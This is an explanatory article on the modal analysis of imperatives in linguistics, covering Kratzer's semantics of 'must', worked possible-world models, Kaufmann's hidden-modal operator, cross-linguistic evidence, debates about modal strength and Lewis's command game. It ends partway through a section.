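# Modal analyses of imperatives: "close the door" as "you must close the door"

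## Background: imperative sentences and the meaning of "must"

An imperative is a sentence with the grammatical form of "close the door". Modal verbs are words such as "must", "may" and "should", which speakers use to talk about what is necessary or possible. The modal analysis of imperatives claims that "close the door" contains an unpronounced "must" and means roughly "you must close the door". Its best-known version comes from the linguist Magdalena Kaufmann. The analysis is controversial, largely because "you must close the door" can be true or false, while people do not treat "close the door" as something that could be either.

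The evidence for that last point is that "That's not true" fails as a reply to "Close the window!" Kaufmann (2019) uses this exchange in *Imperatives*, a survey of the field, to show where the difficulty starts. The addressee could refuse, ask why, or point out that the window is already shut, but there is nothing in the utterance to call false. It still has a meaning, which any speaker of English can tell apart from the meaning of "Open the window!" A century ago, the logician Gottlob Frege granted that a command has a sense but declined to call that sense a thought, because the question of truth does not arise for it.

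This is awkward because formal semantics, the branch of linguistics that states meanings in logical terms, usually begins with truth conditions. To know what "the door is closed" means is to know how things would have to be for it to be true. From there semanticists can work out what each word contributes and which sentences follow from which. Many authors conclude from the failed reply that imperatives have no truth value, while Kaufmann thinks the reply only tests whether the speaker was asserting something.

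Some analyses keep truth conditions, or something like them, without a hidden "must". The performative hypothesis of the 1960s and 1970s treats "open the door" as short for "I order you to open the door", which is true if the speaker gives that order. But applying this treatment to all sentence types turns "the earth is flat" into "I assert that the earth is flat", which a speaker can make true just by asserting it. The logician Richard Montague suggested in a footnote that imperatives have fulfilment conditions instead, so that "close the door" is fulfilled if the addressee closes the door. Kaufmann lists several worries about this. One is that it leaves open why uttering a sentence with fulfilment conditions should direct anybody to do anything. Another is that people readily join imperatives and declaratives, as in "Make the tortillas and in the meantime I'll make the chile", and it is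 hard to see what sort of condition the whole sentence would have.

### The sentence type and the act of commanding

Linguists use commands and requests to find the imperative in a given language, but they define it by its form. English speakers can leave out the subject, Japanese has a special verb ending, and Korean has a particle at the end of the sentence. Kaufmann warns in *Imperative clauses* that philosophers and AI researchers often use "imperative" for any expression that someone uses to command or request. The modal analysis is a claim about imperatives in the grammatical sense.

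A sentence's grammatical form does not determine its use. A parent can give an order with a declarative, such as "You have to be home by seven". Imperatives also have uses other than giving orders. Kaufmann's examples include "Have another cookie!", "Ok, then go to the damn party!" and "Take the A-train", said to a stranger who has asked how to get to Harlem. Some imperatives even express wishes about matters already settled, such as "Please don't have broken another vase!"

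When a speaker orders someone to close the door, we normally assume that they want the door closed, believe the addressee can close it, think the addressee might not have done so unprompted, and expect the addressee to try. Kaufmann points out that each of these can be missing. Someone who recommends the A-train to a stranger need not care whether the stranger reaches Harlem, and someone who uses an imperative to express the hope that a vase is intact doesn't expect anyone to do anything about it.

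Kaufmann has a test for whether these are orders in disguise, in the way that "Can you pass me the salt?" is a request made by asking a question. The salt request can be reported as "I requested the salt by asking my interlocutor if they could pass it", but "She advised him to take the A-train by ordering him to do so" is a bizarre description of the Harlem case. Some imperatives do pass the test. If a child asks for chocolate and the parent says "Finish your pasta", we can fairly report that the parent refused the request by ordering the child to finish the pasta. So a speaker can use an imperative to perform a second act by giving an order, but ordinary advice doesn't work this way.

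Speakers use imperatives to give orders, offer advice and express wishes, but never to describe. Nobody can say "close the door" to report that the addressee is going to close it, or that closing it would be best. A theory therefore needs a meaning loose enough to cover all these uses, and it also has to explain why speakers can't use imperatives to assert things.

### Worlds, propositions and common ground

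The modal analysis draws on the standard treatment of "must", which is based on possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things could have been. *Modality* (Hacquard 2011) gives the examples of a world where the Eiffel Tower is in London and another where it is one millimetre taller. Philosophers argue about what possible worlds are, but linguists generally assume only that people can represent alternatives to how things actually are.

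A proposition can then be treated as the set of worlds in which it is true. The proposition that the door is closed is the set of worlds where the door is closed. A proposition q follows from a proposition p when every world in p is also in q.

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker used the same machinery to describe conversation. The participants have a common ground, which is what they mutually take for granted for the purposes of the conversation. To assert something is to propose adding it to the common ground. For example, before a babysitter tells the parents that the baby is asleep, their common ground allows worlds where the baby is awake. Once the parents accept the assertion, the common ground excludes those worlds.

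A presupposition is a condition that the conversation must already meet for a sentence to be used properly. "The baby is asleep again" presupposes that the baby was asleep earlier, and a listener who answers "no, she isn't" does not dispute that. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026), in *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals*, cite arguments that every language distinguishes what a speaker puts forward from what the speaker relies on. Kaufmann uses presuppositions to keep imperatives from working as reports.

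### Kratzer's account of "must"

"Must" can express different kinds of necessity, which linguists call modal flavours. John must be the murderer, given the evidence. He must go to bed at eight, given his parents' orders, and he must write a dissertation if he wants a doctorate. The linguist Angelika Kratzer argued in the 1970s that these flavours do not come from an ambiguity in the word. Hacquard explains the reasoning with "John may watch TV". The permission might rest on his father's rules, his mother's, a dormitory's or a prison's, and a dictionary that listed a separate "may" for each would need endless entries. A speaker can also add "in view of his father's orders" without redundancy, which would be strange if "may" already contained that information. Single words in French, Italian, Malay and Tamil have the same range of flavours, which we would not expect if the range were an accident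 of vocabulary.

On Kratzer's account, "must" has one meaning with gaps that the context or an "in view of" phrase fills. Its strength stays constant. "Must" always makes a claim about all the worlds in some set, while "may" makes a claim about at least one of them. This explains why "John must be home" is equivalent to "it is not the case that John may be away".

The set is fixed in two steps, which Kratzer (2012), in *The Notional Category of Modality*, calls the modal base and the ordering source. The modal base is the body of facts or information held fixed, and it determines which worlds are under consideration. The ordering source is a set of rules, goals or wishes, also given as propositions, and it ranks those worlds. The ranking rule is short. A world w is at least as good as a world v if every ordering-source proposition true in v is also true in w. Writing A for the ordering source:

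w is at least as good as v if and only if {p in A : p is true in v} ⊆ {p in A : p is true in w}

One world outranks another if it is at least as good and the reverse does not hold. The best worlds are those allowed by the modal base that no other allowed world outranks. The prejacent is the proposition that the modal applies to, here that the addressee closes the door. In the form taught in *Introduction to intensionality* (Potts 2022), the truth condition is that a "must" sentence is true if and only if the prejacent is true in all the best worlds.

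The modal base and ordering source vary from world to world because the facts and rules do. So "you must be quiet" can be true in one dormitory and false in another, and it expresses an ordinary proposition that someone could be mistaken about.

### A model with eight worlds

Suppose the parents are about to go out and the door to the nursery is open. They want the door to be closed, the baby to be asleep, and nothing to be broken. Only the babysitter can close the door, so it ends up closed in exactly the worlds where the babysitter closes it. Each of these three propositions can be true or false, which gives eight worlds.

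| World | Door closed | Baby asleep | Nothing broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | yes | yes | yes |
| w2 | yes | yes | no |
| w3 | yes | no | yes |
| w4 | yes | no | no |
| w5 | no | yes | yes |
| w6 | no | yes | no |
| w7 | no | no | yes |
| w8 | no | no | no |

Suppose the modal base allows all eight worlds and the ordering source consists of the parents' three wishes. All three wishes are true only in w1. Any wish that is true in another world is therefore also true in w1, so w1 ranks above the others and is the only best world. The prejacent is the set of worlds w1 to w4. Since this set contains w1, "you must close the door" is true.

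By the same calculation, the parents' other two wishes are also necessary. Relative to what the parents want, the baby must be asleep and nothing must be broken. The prejacent is true in w3, where the babysitter closes the door and the baby wakes up, but w3 is not one of the best worlds. This leaves open whether w3 counts as compliance.

The ranking matters most when the facts already prevent some wish from being satisfied. Suppose a glass has broken, and the modal base includes that fact. Only w2, w4, w6 and w8 remain, and none of them satisfies all the parents' wishes. A simpler theory, with no ranking, would consider only worlds that fit the facts and satisfy every wish, and now there are none. Any claim about all the members of an empty set is trivially true, so "you must close the door" and "you must leave the door open" would both be true. Kratzer's rule selects w2, the best of the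 remaining worlds, which makes the first sentence true and the second false.

If there is no broken glass but the latch is so loud that closing the door wakes the baby, w1 and w2 are ruled out. The best worlds are then w3, where the door is closed and the baby is awake, and w5, where the door is open and the baby is asleep. Neither outranks the other, because each satisfies a wish that the other doesn't. "You must close the door" and "you must leave the door open" are therefore both false, and the babysitter may do either.

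The ranking is not a score with one point for each satisfied wish, and the documentation of Linglib, a code library that formalises semantic theories, explicitly warns against reading it that way. If closing the door would wake the baby and knock a picture off the wall, only w4 to w8 are left. On a points system, w5 scores two and w4 scores one, so the babysitter must leave the door open. On Kratzer's rule, w4 is still among the best worlds because it is the only remaining one where the door is closed, so the babysitter is not required either to close the door or to leave it open. Many people will feel that the door should obviously stay open. They are probably right, but they are relying on a judgement about how much each wish matters, which a bare list of three wishes does not contain. That judgement would have to be added to the ordering source.

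Ju (2022), in *A logical theory for conditional weak ontic necessity based on context update*, calls Kratzer's theory of modality the most influential in linguistics. Critics dispute some of its details. *Kratzer Semantics*, for instance, argues that the truth condition for "ought" should refer to worlds that are good enough rather than the best ones. The modal analysis of imperatives adopts the theory's general framework.

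### Reporting a requirement and issuing one

The discussion so far treats "you must close the door" as a claim about requirements that already exist. This is the descriptive use, as when an older sibling explains the house rules to the babysitter. The sibling could be mistaken, and someone could sensibly reply, "That's not true, they leave it open these days." When a parent uses the same words to lay down the rule, the use is performative, and it gives the babysitter a new obligation. Kaufmann traces the distinction to the philosopher Hans Kamp, whose *Free Choice Permission* (1974) dealt with permissions.

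According to Schulz's *You may read it now or later*, Kamp started from the view that philosophers had mistakenly applied a logic of description to utterances that change what is allowed. He built on a model by David Lewis, in which one person has authority over another and a set of worlds represents those where the subordinate has obeyed every instruction so far. A command shrinks this set to the worlds where its prejacent is true. A permission enlarges the set, but it is hard to say by how much. For example, if the standing orders are to clean the house and leave the beer alone, "you may have a beer" should add some worlds where the subordinate drinks a beer, but none where the subordinate also leaves the house dirty.

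In a later paper, Kamp considered whether the performative use is only a report by someone well placed to know, and thought this explanation was inadequate. On this explanation, when A, who has authority over B, says "You may take an apple," B reasons that the matter is up to A, that A therefore knows whether the sentence is true, and that A would not knowingly say something false. So B concludes that the permission exists. Lauer quotes Kamp's objection in *Performative uses and the temporal interpretation of modals*. Suppose B takes an apple and A then scolds B, claiming that there was never any permission. If A had merely reported a permission, B could plead only that the report was misleading. But B can say something stronger, that the permission was real because A's words granted it.

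Lauer adds that not every expression of obligation works this way. A parent can impose a curfew with "You must be home by 7pm" or "You have to be home by 7pm". "You are obligated to be home by 7pm" is fine for telling a child about an existing curfew but is a poor way to impose one. Semanticists usually give all three sentences the same truth conditions, so the contrast is a problem for anyone who derives the performative use from truth conditions and the speaker's authority alone.

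Imperatives, by contrast, have no descriptive use. A parent can tell a babysitter "Close that door now!" or "You have to close that door now!" to the same effect, and after either one a bystander can truly report that the babysitter has to close the door. But the bystander needs a sentence with "must" or "have to" for the report, because "close the door" can't describe what the babysitter is required to do.

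## The hidden "must": what an imperative says on the modal analysis

In 1970 David Lewis proposed a version of the performative hypothesis, on which "close the door" means "I command that you close the door". Charlow, in *The Meaning of Imperatives*, quotes his suggestion that non-declarative sentences "ought to be treated as paraphrases of the corresponding performatives". Lewis avoided the problem with "the earth is flat" by making an exception for declaratives.

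Paraphrasing "close the door" as "I command that you close the door" would explain why saying it counts as commanding, since someone who says "I command that you close the door" thereby issues the command. It would also account for reasoning with imperatives. In Charlow's example, a general says "If the weather is good, attack at dawn!", a meteorologist reports that the weather will be good, and the general concludes, "Ah, then attack at dawn!" If "attack" means "I command that you attack", this is an ordinary inference from a conditional.

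But Lewis's paraphrase only fits commands. Someone who says "Get well soon!" isn't commanding a recovery, and a host who says "Have a piece of fruit" isn't commanding anyone to eat. Someone who says "Go on, throw it. Just you dare" would much rather the addressee didn't. A defender could let the verb vary, so that "take the A-train" means "I advise you to take the A-train" and "get well soon" means "I wish that you get well soon". But a hearer would then have to know what the speaker is doing to work out what the sentence means, and the meaning was supposed to help explain what the speaker is doing. Charlow objects that Lewis's analysis reverses the order of explanation in this way, and the objection is hard to answer.

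### The imperative operator

Kaufmann developed her alternative in a 2006 dissertation, which she wrote under the name Magdalena Schwager, and in a 2012 book. She replaces the hidden "I command" with a hidden "must". Kaufmann (2022), in *A compositional take on directive microvariation*, gives "You must close the door!" and "Close the door!" the same logical form, which is the structure that the rules of meaning apply to:

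□R close(you, the door)

The box is a necessity modal. In "you must close the door" speakers pronounce it as "must", and in "close the door" it is the unpronounced imperative operator. R stands for the modal flavour, which the context supplies. The rest is the prejacent. The whole sentence is true in a world w if and only if the addressee closes the door in every world that is accessible from w according to R. In the vocabulary of Kratzer's account, the accessible worlds are the best worlds, so R packs a modal base and an ordering source into one letter. Written out:

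"close the door" is true in w if and only if best(w) ⊆ {v : the addressee closes the door in v}

In the nursery example with all eight worlds, "close the door" therefore expresses the same true proposition as "you must close the door". The two sentences differ because the imperative operator also has presuppositions, described in the next section, that limit when a speaker can use it.

### Changing the ordering source

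Since R comes from the context, orders, advice and wishes can all have the same logical form. When a parent tells the babysitter to close the door, the ordering source consists of the parent's orders, and the prejacent is necessary given those orders.

Suppose instead that a stranger asks how to get to Harlem and is told "Take the A-train." The modal base contains the facts about the subway and where the stranger is standing. The ordering source contains the stranger's goals, which might be to reach Harlem and to be there within half an hour. In some of the allowed worlds the stranger walks and arrives late, and in others the stranger takes a slow local train that needs an hour. The stranger achieves both goals only in the worlds where they take the A-train. These are the best worlds, so "take the A-train" is true. The speaker's wishes are irrelevant. If a supervisor says the same words to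 a mechanic with a job in Harlem, the facts about the subway may be the same, but the ordering source is now the supervisor's instructions, and the sentence works as an order.

With "Get well soon!", the modal base leaves open whether the addressee will recover quickly or slowly, and the ordering source contains what the speaker wants. The addressee recovers soon in all the best worlds. This can be true without anyone choosing an action, which is why the analysis can cover wishes.

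Kaufmann treats invitations similarly, taking the ordering source for "Have a seat" to be the addressee's desires. The hearer therefore has to work out whose rules, goals or wishes are at issue, as people already do for "must", but does not need to know in advance whether the speaker is ordering, advising or inviting.

However, a free choice of ordering source would allow too much. Kaufmann marks "Get work done on the train!" as a poor way to wish a friend a productive journey. Wish-imperatives are normally good only when everyone takes for granted that the addressee can't control the outcome, as with "Please be rich!", which someone might think to themselves before a blind date. English also has a few set phrases, including "Get well soon!" and "Have a good life!" According to Kaufmann's survey, Greek speakers don't use imperatives for wishes and use subjunctives instead. The truth condition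 doesn't predict any of this, so the analysis needs further restrictions.

### Reasoning with imperatives

The analysis can fit these uses, but that is not yet a reason to believe in the hidden modal. One kind of evidence comes from inference. *Iffy Endorsements* (Kaufmann and Kaufmann 2021) compares two conversations. In both, B says that it's hot inside. In one, A replies, "If it's hot inside, you should open the window. So you should open the window." In the other, A replies, "If it's hot inside, open the window. So open the window." The conclusion seems to follow equally well in both.

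The modal analysis explains why by using Kratzer's view that an if-clause adds its content to the modal base. Suppose there are four worlds, one for each combination of hot or mild weather and open or closed window. Suppose also that the ordering source contains only the wish that nobody swelters, which fails only where it is hot and the window is closed. The other three worlds are all best worlds, and the window is closed in one of them, so "open the window" is false if the modal base allows all four. Adding "it's hot" to the modal base leaves only the two hot worlds, and the window is open in the better one, so "if it's hot inside, open the window" is true. Once B has established that it is hot, the modal base includes that information without an if-clause, and "open the window" is true for the same reason.

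The parallel holds for conditionals about goals. "If you want to do semantics, study logic", said to someone who does, supports "So study logic", just as the version with "you have to" supports "So you have to study logic". It also holds for inferences without an if-clause. In an example from *Fine-tuning natural language imperatives* (Kaufmann 2014), someone is told "Take any book that is on the desk". If Kindaichi's grammar of Japanese is on the desk, it follows that they should take it. The parallel fails when a speaker names the means to a goal and then advises against the goal, which matters for the question of whose wishes an imperative expresses.

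Lewis's paraphrase can also handle some of these inferences, as the general's order shows, so they are better evidence for some background proposition than for a "must" in particular. "Shut the door, although you may leave it open" provides more specific evidence because it sounds contradictory. Charlow points out that we'd expect this if "shut the door" expresses a necessity. It would then be true only if the addressee shuts the door in all the best worlds, while "you may leave it open" is true only if the door stays open in at least one best world. They can't both be true if the two modals have the same modal base and ordering source. Lewis's version, "I command that you shut the door, although you may leave it open", is strange but not contradictory in the same sense, because a confused speaker might issue both the command and the permission.

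Charlow's other example is "Take the day off, although of course you may come in", which is bad even though a boss would normally say "take the day off" to give permission. This example is harder for Kaufmann to explain, because if the ordering source for "take the day off" is what the employee wants, and the ordering source for "you may come in" is what the boss allows, there is no contradiction. She would have to say that the hearer naturally reads both with the same ordering source, or that something else makes the sentence bad.

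Charlow himself doesn't think such data settle the matter. He constructs a parody analysis in which the question "Did Bobby eat his vegetables?" means that Bobby might have eaten his vegetables. This would explain why it is odd to say "Although Sue must be out of town, is she coming into the office today?", since the two halves would contradict each other. But hardly any semanticist thinks that questions mean "might" propositions. Most take a question to mean a set of possible answers, from which a hearer can work out the "might" proposition. Similarly, "close the door" could reliably convey a "must" proposition without meaning it.

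### Imperatives inside other sentences

Embedded imperatives are harder to explain away, because their "must" has to combine with the meaning of a larger sentence. Until the late 1990s most linguists assumed that imperatives never embed. Kaufmann's survey collects the counterexamples, many of which are speech reports.

Anyone can quote an imperative, so the examples have to exclude quotation. In "John said help me", "me" can refer to the person now speaking, and the sentence then means roughly that John said the addressee should help that person. In a quotation, "me" would have to refer to John. In "Every professor said buy his book", "his" refers to a different professor in each case, which is impossible in a single quotation. Slovenian has a more explicit example in *Rekel je, da poslušaj*, "He said that you should listen", where an imperative verb follows *da*, the ordinary word for "that",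 which does not introduce quotations.

If the imperative contains a necessity modal, these sentences need no special rule. "Say" combines with a proposition, and "help me" expresses the proposition that the addressee should help me. An analysis where imperatives don't express propositions needs either another meaning for "say" or an additional rule for combining it with an imperative.

Imperatives still aren't freely interchangeable with "should" clauses. German speakers may allow embedded imperatives only under *sagen*, "say", while Slovenian and Korean speakers allow them under any verb of directing. In Slovenian, the person giving the direction also can't be the subject of the embedded imperative. A speaker can't use one to report "You said you should help yourself", although the version with "should" makes sense. The linguist Adrian Stegovec connects this restriction with the lack of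 first person singular imperatives across languages. So the operator, whatever it is, has conditions that an ordinary "should" lacks, even in embedded clauses.

More strikingly, Slovenian allows imperatives in relative clauses. A speaker can point to two bottles and say the equivalent of "This is the wine that drink, and this is the wine that spill", meaning that one wine is for drinking and the other for pouring away. Each relative clause has to describe its wine by something that is true of it. "Wine that you should drink" does this, but it is difficult to see how a pure act of commanding could. German also allows imperative verbs in some relative clauses, provided the clauses have main-clause word order.

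Stegovec and Kaufmann argue that the Slovenian verb form in these relative clauses is a real imperative, because the clauses keep the restrictions of ordinary imperatives. For example, "The book that you should buy is sold out" is bad in Slovenian with an imperative in the relative clause, because the addressee can't buy the book, but a version about a book that the addressee should buy as soon as it comes out is fine. This is good evidence that Slovenian imperatives are modal. It bears on English only if imperatives have the same meaning in both languages, since English allows at most a few imperatives in relative clauses, and only in clauses that don't help identify what the speaker is talking about.

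### Languages that pronounce the modal

The most direct evidence for the hidden "must" would be a language where speakers can pronounce it. Liao (2026), in *Modals in imperatives*, argues that Mandarin and Taiwanese Southern Min are such languages. "Close the door!" in Mandarin can be *guan men* or *yao guan men*, where *yao* is a modal that means "must" or "should" in ordinary statements. Adding it makes the request more insistent, somewhat like "do" in "Do close the door!" The modal can appear in commands ("Pay your tax!"), advice ("Eat some more!"), suggestions ("Take the Blue Line!") and wishes ("Please be there!"), nearly the same range that Kaufmann gets by varying the ordering source. The modal is required with the adverb *qianwan*, "by all means".

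*Yao* can also mean "be going to", but Liao argues that it doesn't just mark future time in these sentences, because its Southern Min counterpart, *ai*, has no future meaning and still appears in imperatives. The Southern Min words for "will" can't replace *ai* there. Southern Min also uses different negative prefixes to issue a prohibition and to report one. *M-thang* with "close the door" means "Don't close the door!", whereas *bo-thang* reports that someone has no way to close it. Mandarin speakers likewise shorten *bu-yao*, "must not", to *bie* when they issue a prohibition, but not when they report that someone doesn't want to do something.

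A critic can object that *yao guan men* is just a declarative, "(you) must close the door", in its performative use. Neither language has a special verb form for imperatives, and both allow declaratives without a subject, so Liao identifies imperatives mainly by their function. Liao has some evidence against the objection. The missing subject of these sentences always refers to the addressee, whereas in a declarative it can refer to whoever is under discussion, and *qianwan* doesn't occur in declaratives. These tests make Liao's reading plausible, but they can't be as decisive as an overt "must" next to an unmistakable imperative verb.

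### How strong is the modal?

Linguists who accept that imperatives contain a hidden modal disagree about which modal it is. "Must" expresses strong necessity, while "should" and "ought to" express weak necessity. "You should close the door, but you don't have to" is consistent, but replacing "should" with "must" makes it contradictory. "May" and "can" express possibility.

Kaufmann treats an unmodified imperative as expressing necessity, and her survey sets out the alternatives. David Medeiros (2013) took the imperative's modal operator to be a weak necessity modal like "should". Patrick Grosz (2009) let its strength vary, and Charlow describes him as giving commands a necessity modal and permissions a possibility modal. Despina Oikonomou argues that the modal is basically one of possibility. Her *Imperatives are existential modals* contrasts two uses of "Open the window". The sentence reads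 like "you can open the window" if the addressee wants to open it, and like "you must" if a professor says it to a student out of the blue.

Invitations and replies to requests for permission are the hard cases for strong necessity. Here is how each account would paraphrase "Have a seat", said to a guest, and "Go ahead, open it", said to someone who has asked "Can I open the window?"

| Account | "Have a seat" | "Go ahead, open it" |
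|---|---|---|
| Strong necessity | Given what you want, you must sit | Given your goals, you must open it |
| Weak necessity | You should sit | You should open it |
| Variable strength | You may sit | You may open it |
| Possibility, sometimes strengthened | Your sitting fits with what I want | Your opening it fits with what I want |

Strong necessity handles the guest example better than one might expect, because the "must" is relative to the guest's own desires and so does not oblige the guest to do anything. Kaufmann also observes that people who use imperatives this way assume that the addressee already wants to do the thing and will do it unless they decline. "You may sit" doesn't convey this assumption, and sounds more like a judge than a host. "You should sit" works fairly well, though it suggests that the guest needs advice.

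The window example is harder to explain. The person who asked already knows their own goals and wanted to find out whether the other person objected. "Given your goals, you must open it" doesn't answer that. A defender of strong necessity can say that nobody would utter it while objecting, so the hearer infers that there is no objection. But then the main point of the reply is something the hearer has to infer, not part of what the imperative means. "You should open it" has the same problem. A possibility modal gives the right answer directly, since "Can I?" is a question about what is possible.

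Other cases favour a necessity modal. "I hereby allow you to leave through the back door, and I hereby allow you to leave through the front door" is stilted but fine. Kaufmann notes that "OK, leave through the back door, and OK, leave through the front door" is bad in any context. If each imperative only expressed a possibility, the two would be as compatible as the two permissions, and Charlow's "Take the day off, although of course you may come in" would also be fine. But Kaufmann also discusses a speaker who allows the addressee a single piece of fruit, says "Have a pear! Have an apple!" and adds that they can't tell which it will be. This is acceptable, even though two necessities would conflict here. She says that such permissions behave like an order to take one or the other. Perhaps the fruit example works because the speaker is obviously listing options, but any of these accounts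 would still have to explain that.

The clash in "Shut the door, although you may leave it open" is a problem for weak necessity in particular. "You should shut the door, although you may leave it open" is consistent, so if "shut the door" meant the same as "you should shut the door", adding the permission ought to be just as easy. Kaufmann and Kaufmann nevertheless describe the operator as the same type of modal as "should", "must" and "ought to", though not necessarily synonymous with any of them. Even for the analysis's main proponents, then, "must" is a convenient approximation.

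### From possibility to necessity

Anyone who starts from possibility has to explain how orders become so strong. The usual answer is exhaustification, which means adding that the option mentioned is the only one. Suppose the babysitter can either close the door or leave it open. If closing it is possible, and no other option is possible, then the door is closed in all the best worlds:

◇(you close the door) and not ◇(you leave it open) = □(you close the door)

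Oikonomou (2022), in *Detecting variable force in imperatives*, points out that Kaufmann's own account includes this step. Asked "How could I save money?", someone can answer "Stop buying cigarettes, for example!" This doesn't mean that the addressee must stop buying cigarettes, even relative to the goal of saving money, because there are other ways to save. So Kaufmann builds the imperative operator from a possibility modal and an unpronounced "only", which together express necessity by default, and "for example" removes the "only". Oikonomou instead treats the imperative as a possibility by default. It becomes stronger only when the speaker emphasises a word in a way that brings alternatives to mind, and the hearer infers that the speaker is ruling those alternatives out. The two accounts therefore differ less than the labels "necessity" and "possibility" suggest.

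Oikonomou's best-developed argument that imperatives contain a possibility modal uses the word "only". "Only paint the round table" can mean that the helper doesn't have to paint the other tables, or that the helper must not paint them. In Greek, a speaker can move "only the round table" to the front of the sentence, and "only" then applies to the whole modal claim. If the imperative contains a necessity modal, the sentence should then mean "the round table is the only one you must paint", which leaves the helper free to paint the others. If it contains a possibility modal, the sentence should mean "the round table is the only one you may paint", which forbids painting the others. Oikonomou finds that the Greek sentence has the second meaning. She also uses this finding against Grosz's view that an imperative can contain either modal, because on that view the sentence should have both meanings.

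The data fit the argument imperfectly. In her online pilot study with 27 Greek speakers, imperatives with "only" at the front scored an average of 82 out of 100 for naturalness in contexts where the speaker was forbidding something, and 57 in contexts where the speaker was releasing the addressee from an obligation. The difference is clear, but 57 is high for a reading that should be unavailable. Speakers of Hungarian and Serbian reported the same pattern as in Greek, but two Bulgarian speakers did not find it with imperatives.

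Another problem is that Oikonomou's comparison uses *hriazete*, "need", as its necessity modal, while the modal analysis proposes a hidden "must". She acknowledges that *prepi*, "must", behaves differently, because speakers prefer to interpret it as applying to the whole "only" claim even when "only" comes first. That gives "you must paint only the round table", which also forbids painting the others. So the experiment makes a hidden "need" unlikely, but a Greek imperative with a hidden *prepi* would fit the main result about as well as one with a hidden "may".

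English provides independent evidence that imperatives contain a possibility modal. Francis (2019) imagines a professor telling students that they no longer have to finish an exam: "Put down your pens. Close your exam papers, even!" This works as permission but not as a command, although "You even have to close your exam papers" can state a requirement. A plain "must" in the imperative would not explain this contrast. If a command is instead a possibility modal plus a hidden "only", "even" conflicts with "only", because "even" implies that something else holds too and "only" denies it. Francis makes a related argument from "any" in *Licensing free choice any on an existential semantics for imperatives*. "Pick any card" is natural and "You must pick any card" is not, which makes sense if "any" combines with a possibility modal before that modal is strengthened. Both arguments fit Kaufmann's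 two-part operator as well as Oikonomou's account, but they count against an imperative that contains only a simple "must" or "should".

Grosz's main evidence for variable strength came from German particles. *Ruhig*, which conveys something like "don't worry", goes with *kannst*, "can", but not with *musst*, "must". Kaufmann, then writing as Schwager, reports in *Modality and speech acts* that Grosz concluded the particle has to match the strength of a modal in the sentence. Since *ruhig* also occurs in imperatives that give permission, those imperatives would contain a possibility modal. But Frühauf (2026), in *The German discourse particles 'JA' and 'ruhig'*, finds *ruhig* with weak necessity modals too, and warns against using *ruhig* or *JA* to diagnose strength. On this account, *ruhig* requires that the person whose attitude is at issue is indifferent between the two outcomes, and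 that someone might think the opposite outcome is required. That fits "go ahead, open it" whatever modal the sentence contains. Without the particles, the case for varying the modal is fairly weak, especially as Kaufmann objects that imperatives have a similar range of uses in many languages, which would be a strange coincidence if the form were ambiguous.

In the same 2022 paper, Oikonomou moves away from a fixed possibility modal. When a Greek speaker adds an adverb of necessity or possibility, the imperative takes on the adverb's strength. She therefore proposes that the imperative form only restricts attention to worlds that fit the speaker's desires, and that it expresses possibility when nothing else in the sentence determines the strength. This makes little practical difference for "close the door" as an order. Kaufmann, Grosz and Oikonomou all arrive at the claim that the addressee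 closes the door in all the best worlds. Of the four proposals, only Medeiros's "should" makes a weaker claim.

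## How a necessity statement comes to work as a command

The imperative operator gives "close the door" the same truth condition as "you must close the door", but only the second sentence can report a rule. The modal analysis therefore needs something beyond the truth condition to explain why the imperative cannot. Ideally, this would also explain how a claim about the best worlds can get someone to close the door.

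### Lewis's language game

David Lewis's model of commands and permissions, which Kamp built on, offers an answer to the second half of this problem. In *A problem about permission* (1979) Lewis presents it as a game with three players: a Master, a subordinate called the Slave, and an onlooker called the Kibitzer. Two sets of worlds matter at each moment. The accessible worlds are those that the past still leaves open, so this set only ever shrinks. The permissible worlds are those in which the subordinate stays within the Master's instructions so far. Lewis forms an imperative sentence by putting an exclamation mark before a prejacent p:

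!p is true if and only if p is true in every world that is both accessible and permissible

This is much like the truth condition of "must", but with a set of permissible worlds instead of a ranking. Every world is permissible when the game begins. The set changes only when the Master tells the subordinate that something is required or allowed and the sentence would otherwise be false. It then changes so that the sentence is true. The subordinate's role is to try to keep the actual world permissible.

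In the nursery model, the parent is the Master, the babysitter is the subordinate, and all eight worlds start out accessible and permissible. If they all stayed permissible, "Close the door" would be false, because the door stays open in w5 to w8. Those four worlds therefore stop being permissible, which leaves w1 to w4 and makes the sentence true. Under Lewis's rule for commands, the new set of permissible worlds is the intersection of the old set with the prejacent. No other worlds drop out, because the parent has commanded nothing else. The babysitter closes the door in every world that is still permissible, and therefore tries to close it in the actual one.

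Players can also use the same sentence in other ways. The Master can say "! the Slave carries rocks all day" to get the rocks carried. The Slave can say it to the onlooker to get sympathy, and either the Slave or the onlooker can say it to remind a forgetful Master. The set of permissible worlds adjusts only in the first case. In the others, the speaker has to get the facts right, as with any report. Lewis insists that the sentence has the same truth condition in every use, because his rule for commands depends on what would make the sentence true.

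Lewis's exclamation mark behaves like a "must" that people can use either to command or to report. This fits English "must" well, but not English imperatives, which can't be used to report. A speaker can say "You have to carry rocks all day, you poor thing" as a kind remark about someone's situation, but "Carry rocks all day, you poor thing" doesn't work that way. Kaufmann gives imperatives the same truth condition as "must" sentences and adds conditions that rule out the reporting use.

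### The conditions on the imperative operator

The conditions are presuppositions that refer to a standard, the rules, goals or wishes that supply the ordering source. In Kaufmann and Kaufmann's version, a speaker can properly say "close the door" only if they have perfect knowledge of what the standard requires and think the addressee might or might not close the door. A further condition is that either nobody controls whether the door gets closed or the context is practical. A context is practical when the addressee faces a decision problem, the prejacent helps to answer it, and the standard is decisive.

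"Perfect knowledge" covers only the information that bears on the addressee's choice. A parent can tell the babysitter to close the door without remembering the house rule about biscuits. If the speaker lacks this knowledge, a "must" sentence still works as a report, and other people can correct it. In *Imperatives as (non-)modals*, Jary and Kissine discuss a soldier who hears "You must empty the trash!" and answers that it isn't true, because the sergeant never said so. According to Kaufmann and Kaufmann, such a reply settles, after the fact, that the sentence was a report. "Empty the trash!" can't be a report, so the soldier can't correct it in the same way.

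The requirement that both outcomes be open explains why "Clean the latrines, but you're not going to" is bizarre, while "You should clean the latrines, but you're not going to" is merely pessimistic. The condition also fails if the speaker is sure that the addressee will do it anyway. If the babysitter announces "I need to close that door" and a parent replies "Close the door!", the parent sounds as if they hadn't been listening. The condition concerns the speaker's information, so the facts themselves may be long settled. In an example that Jary and Kissine borrow, an archaeologist about to unwrap a mummy says, "Please, be born before 4000 BC!", which makes sense only until the mummy has been dated.

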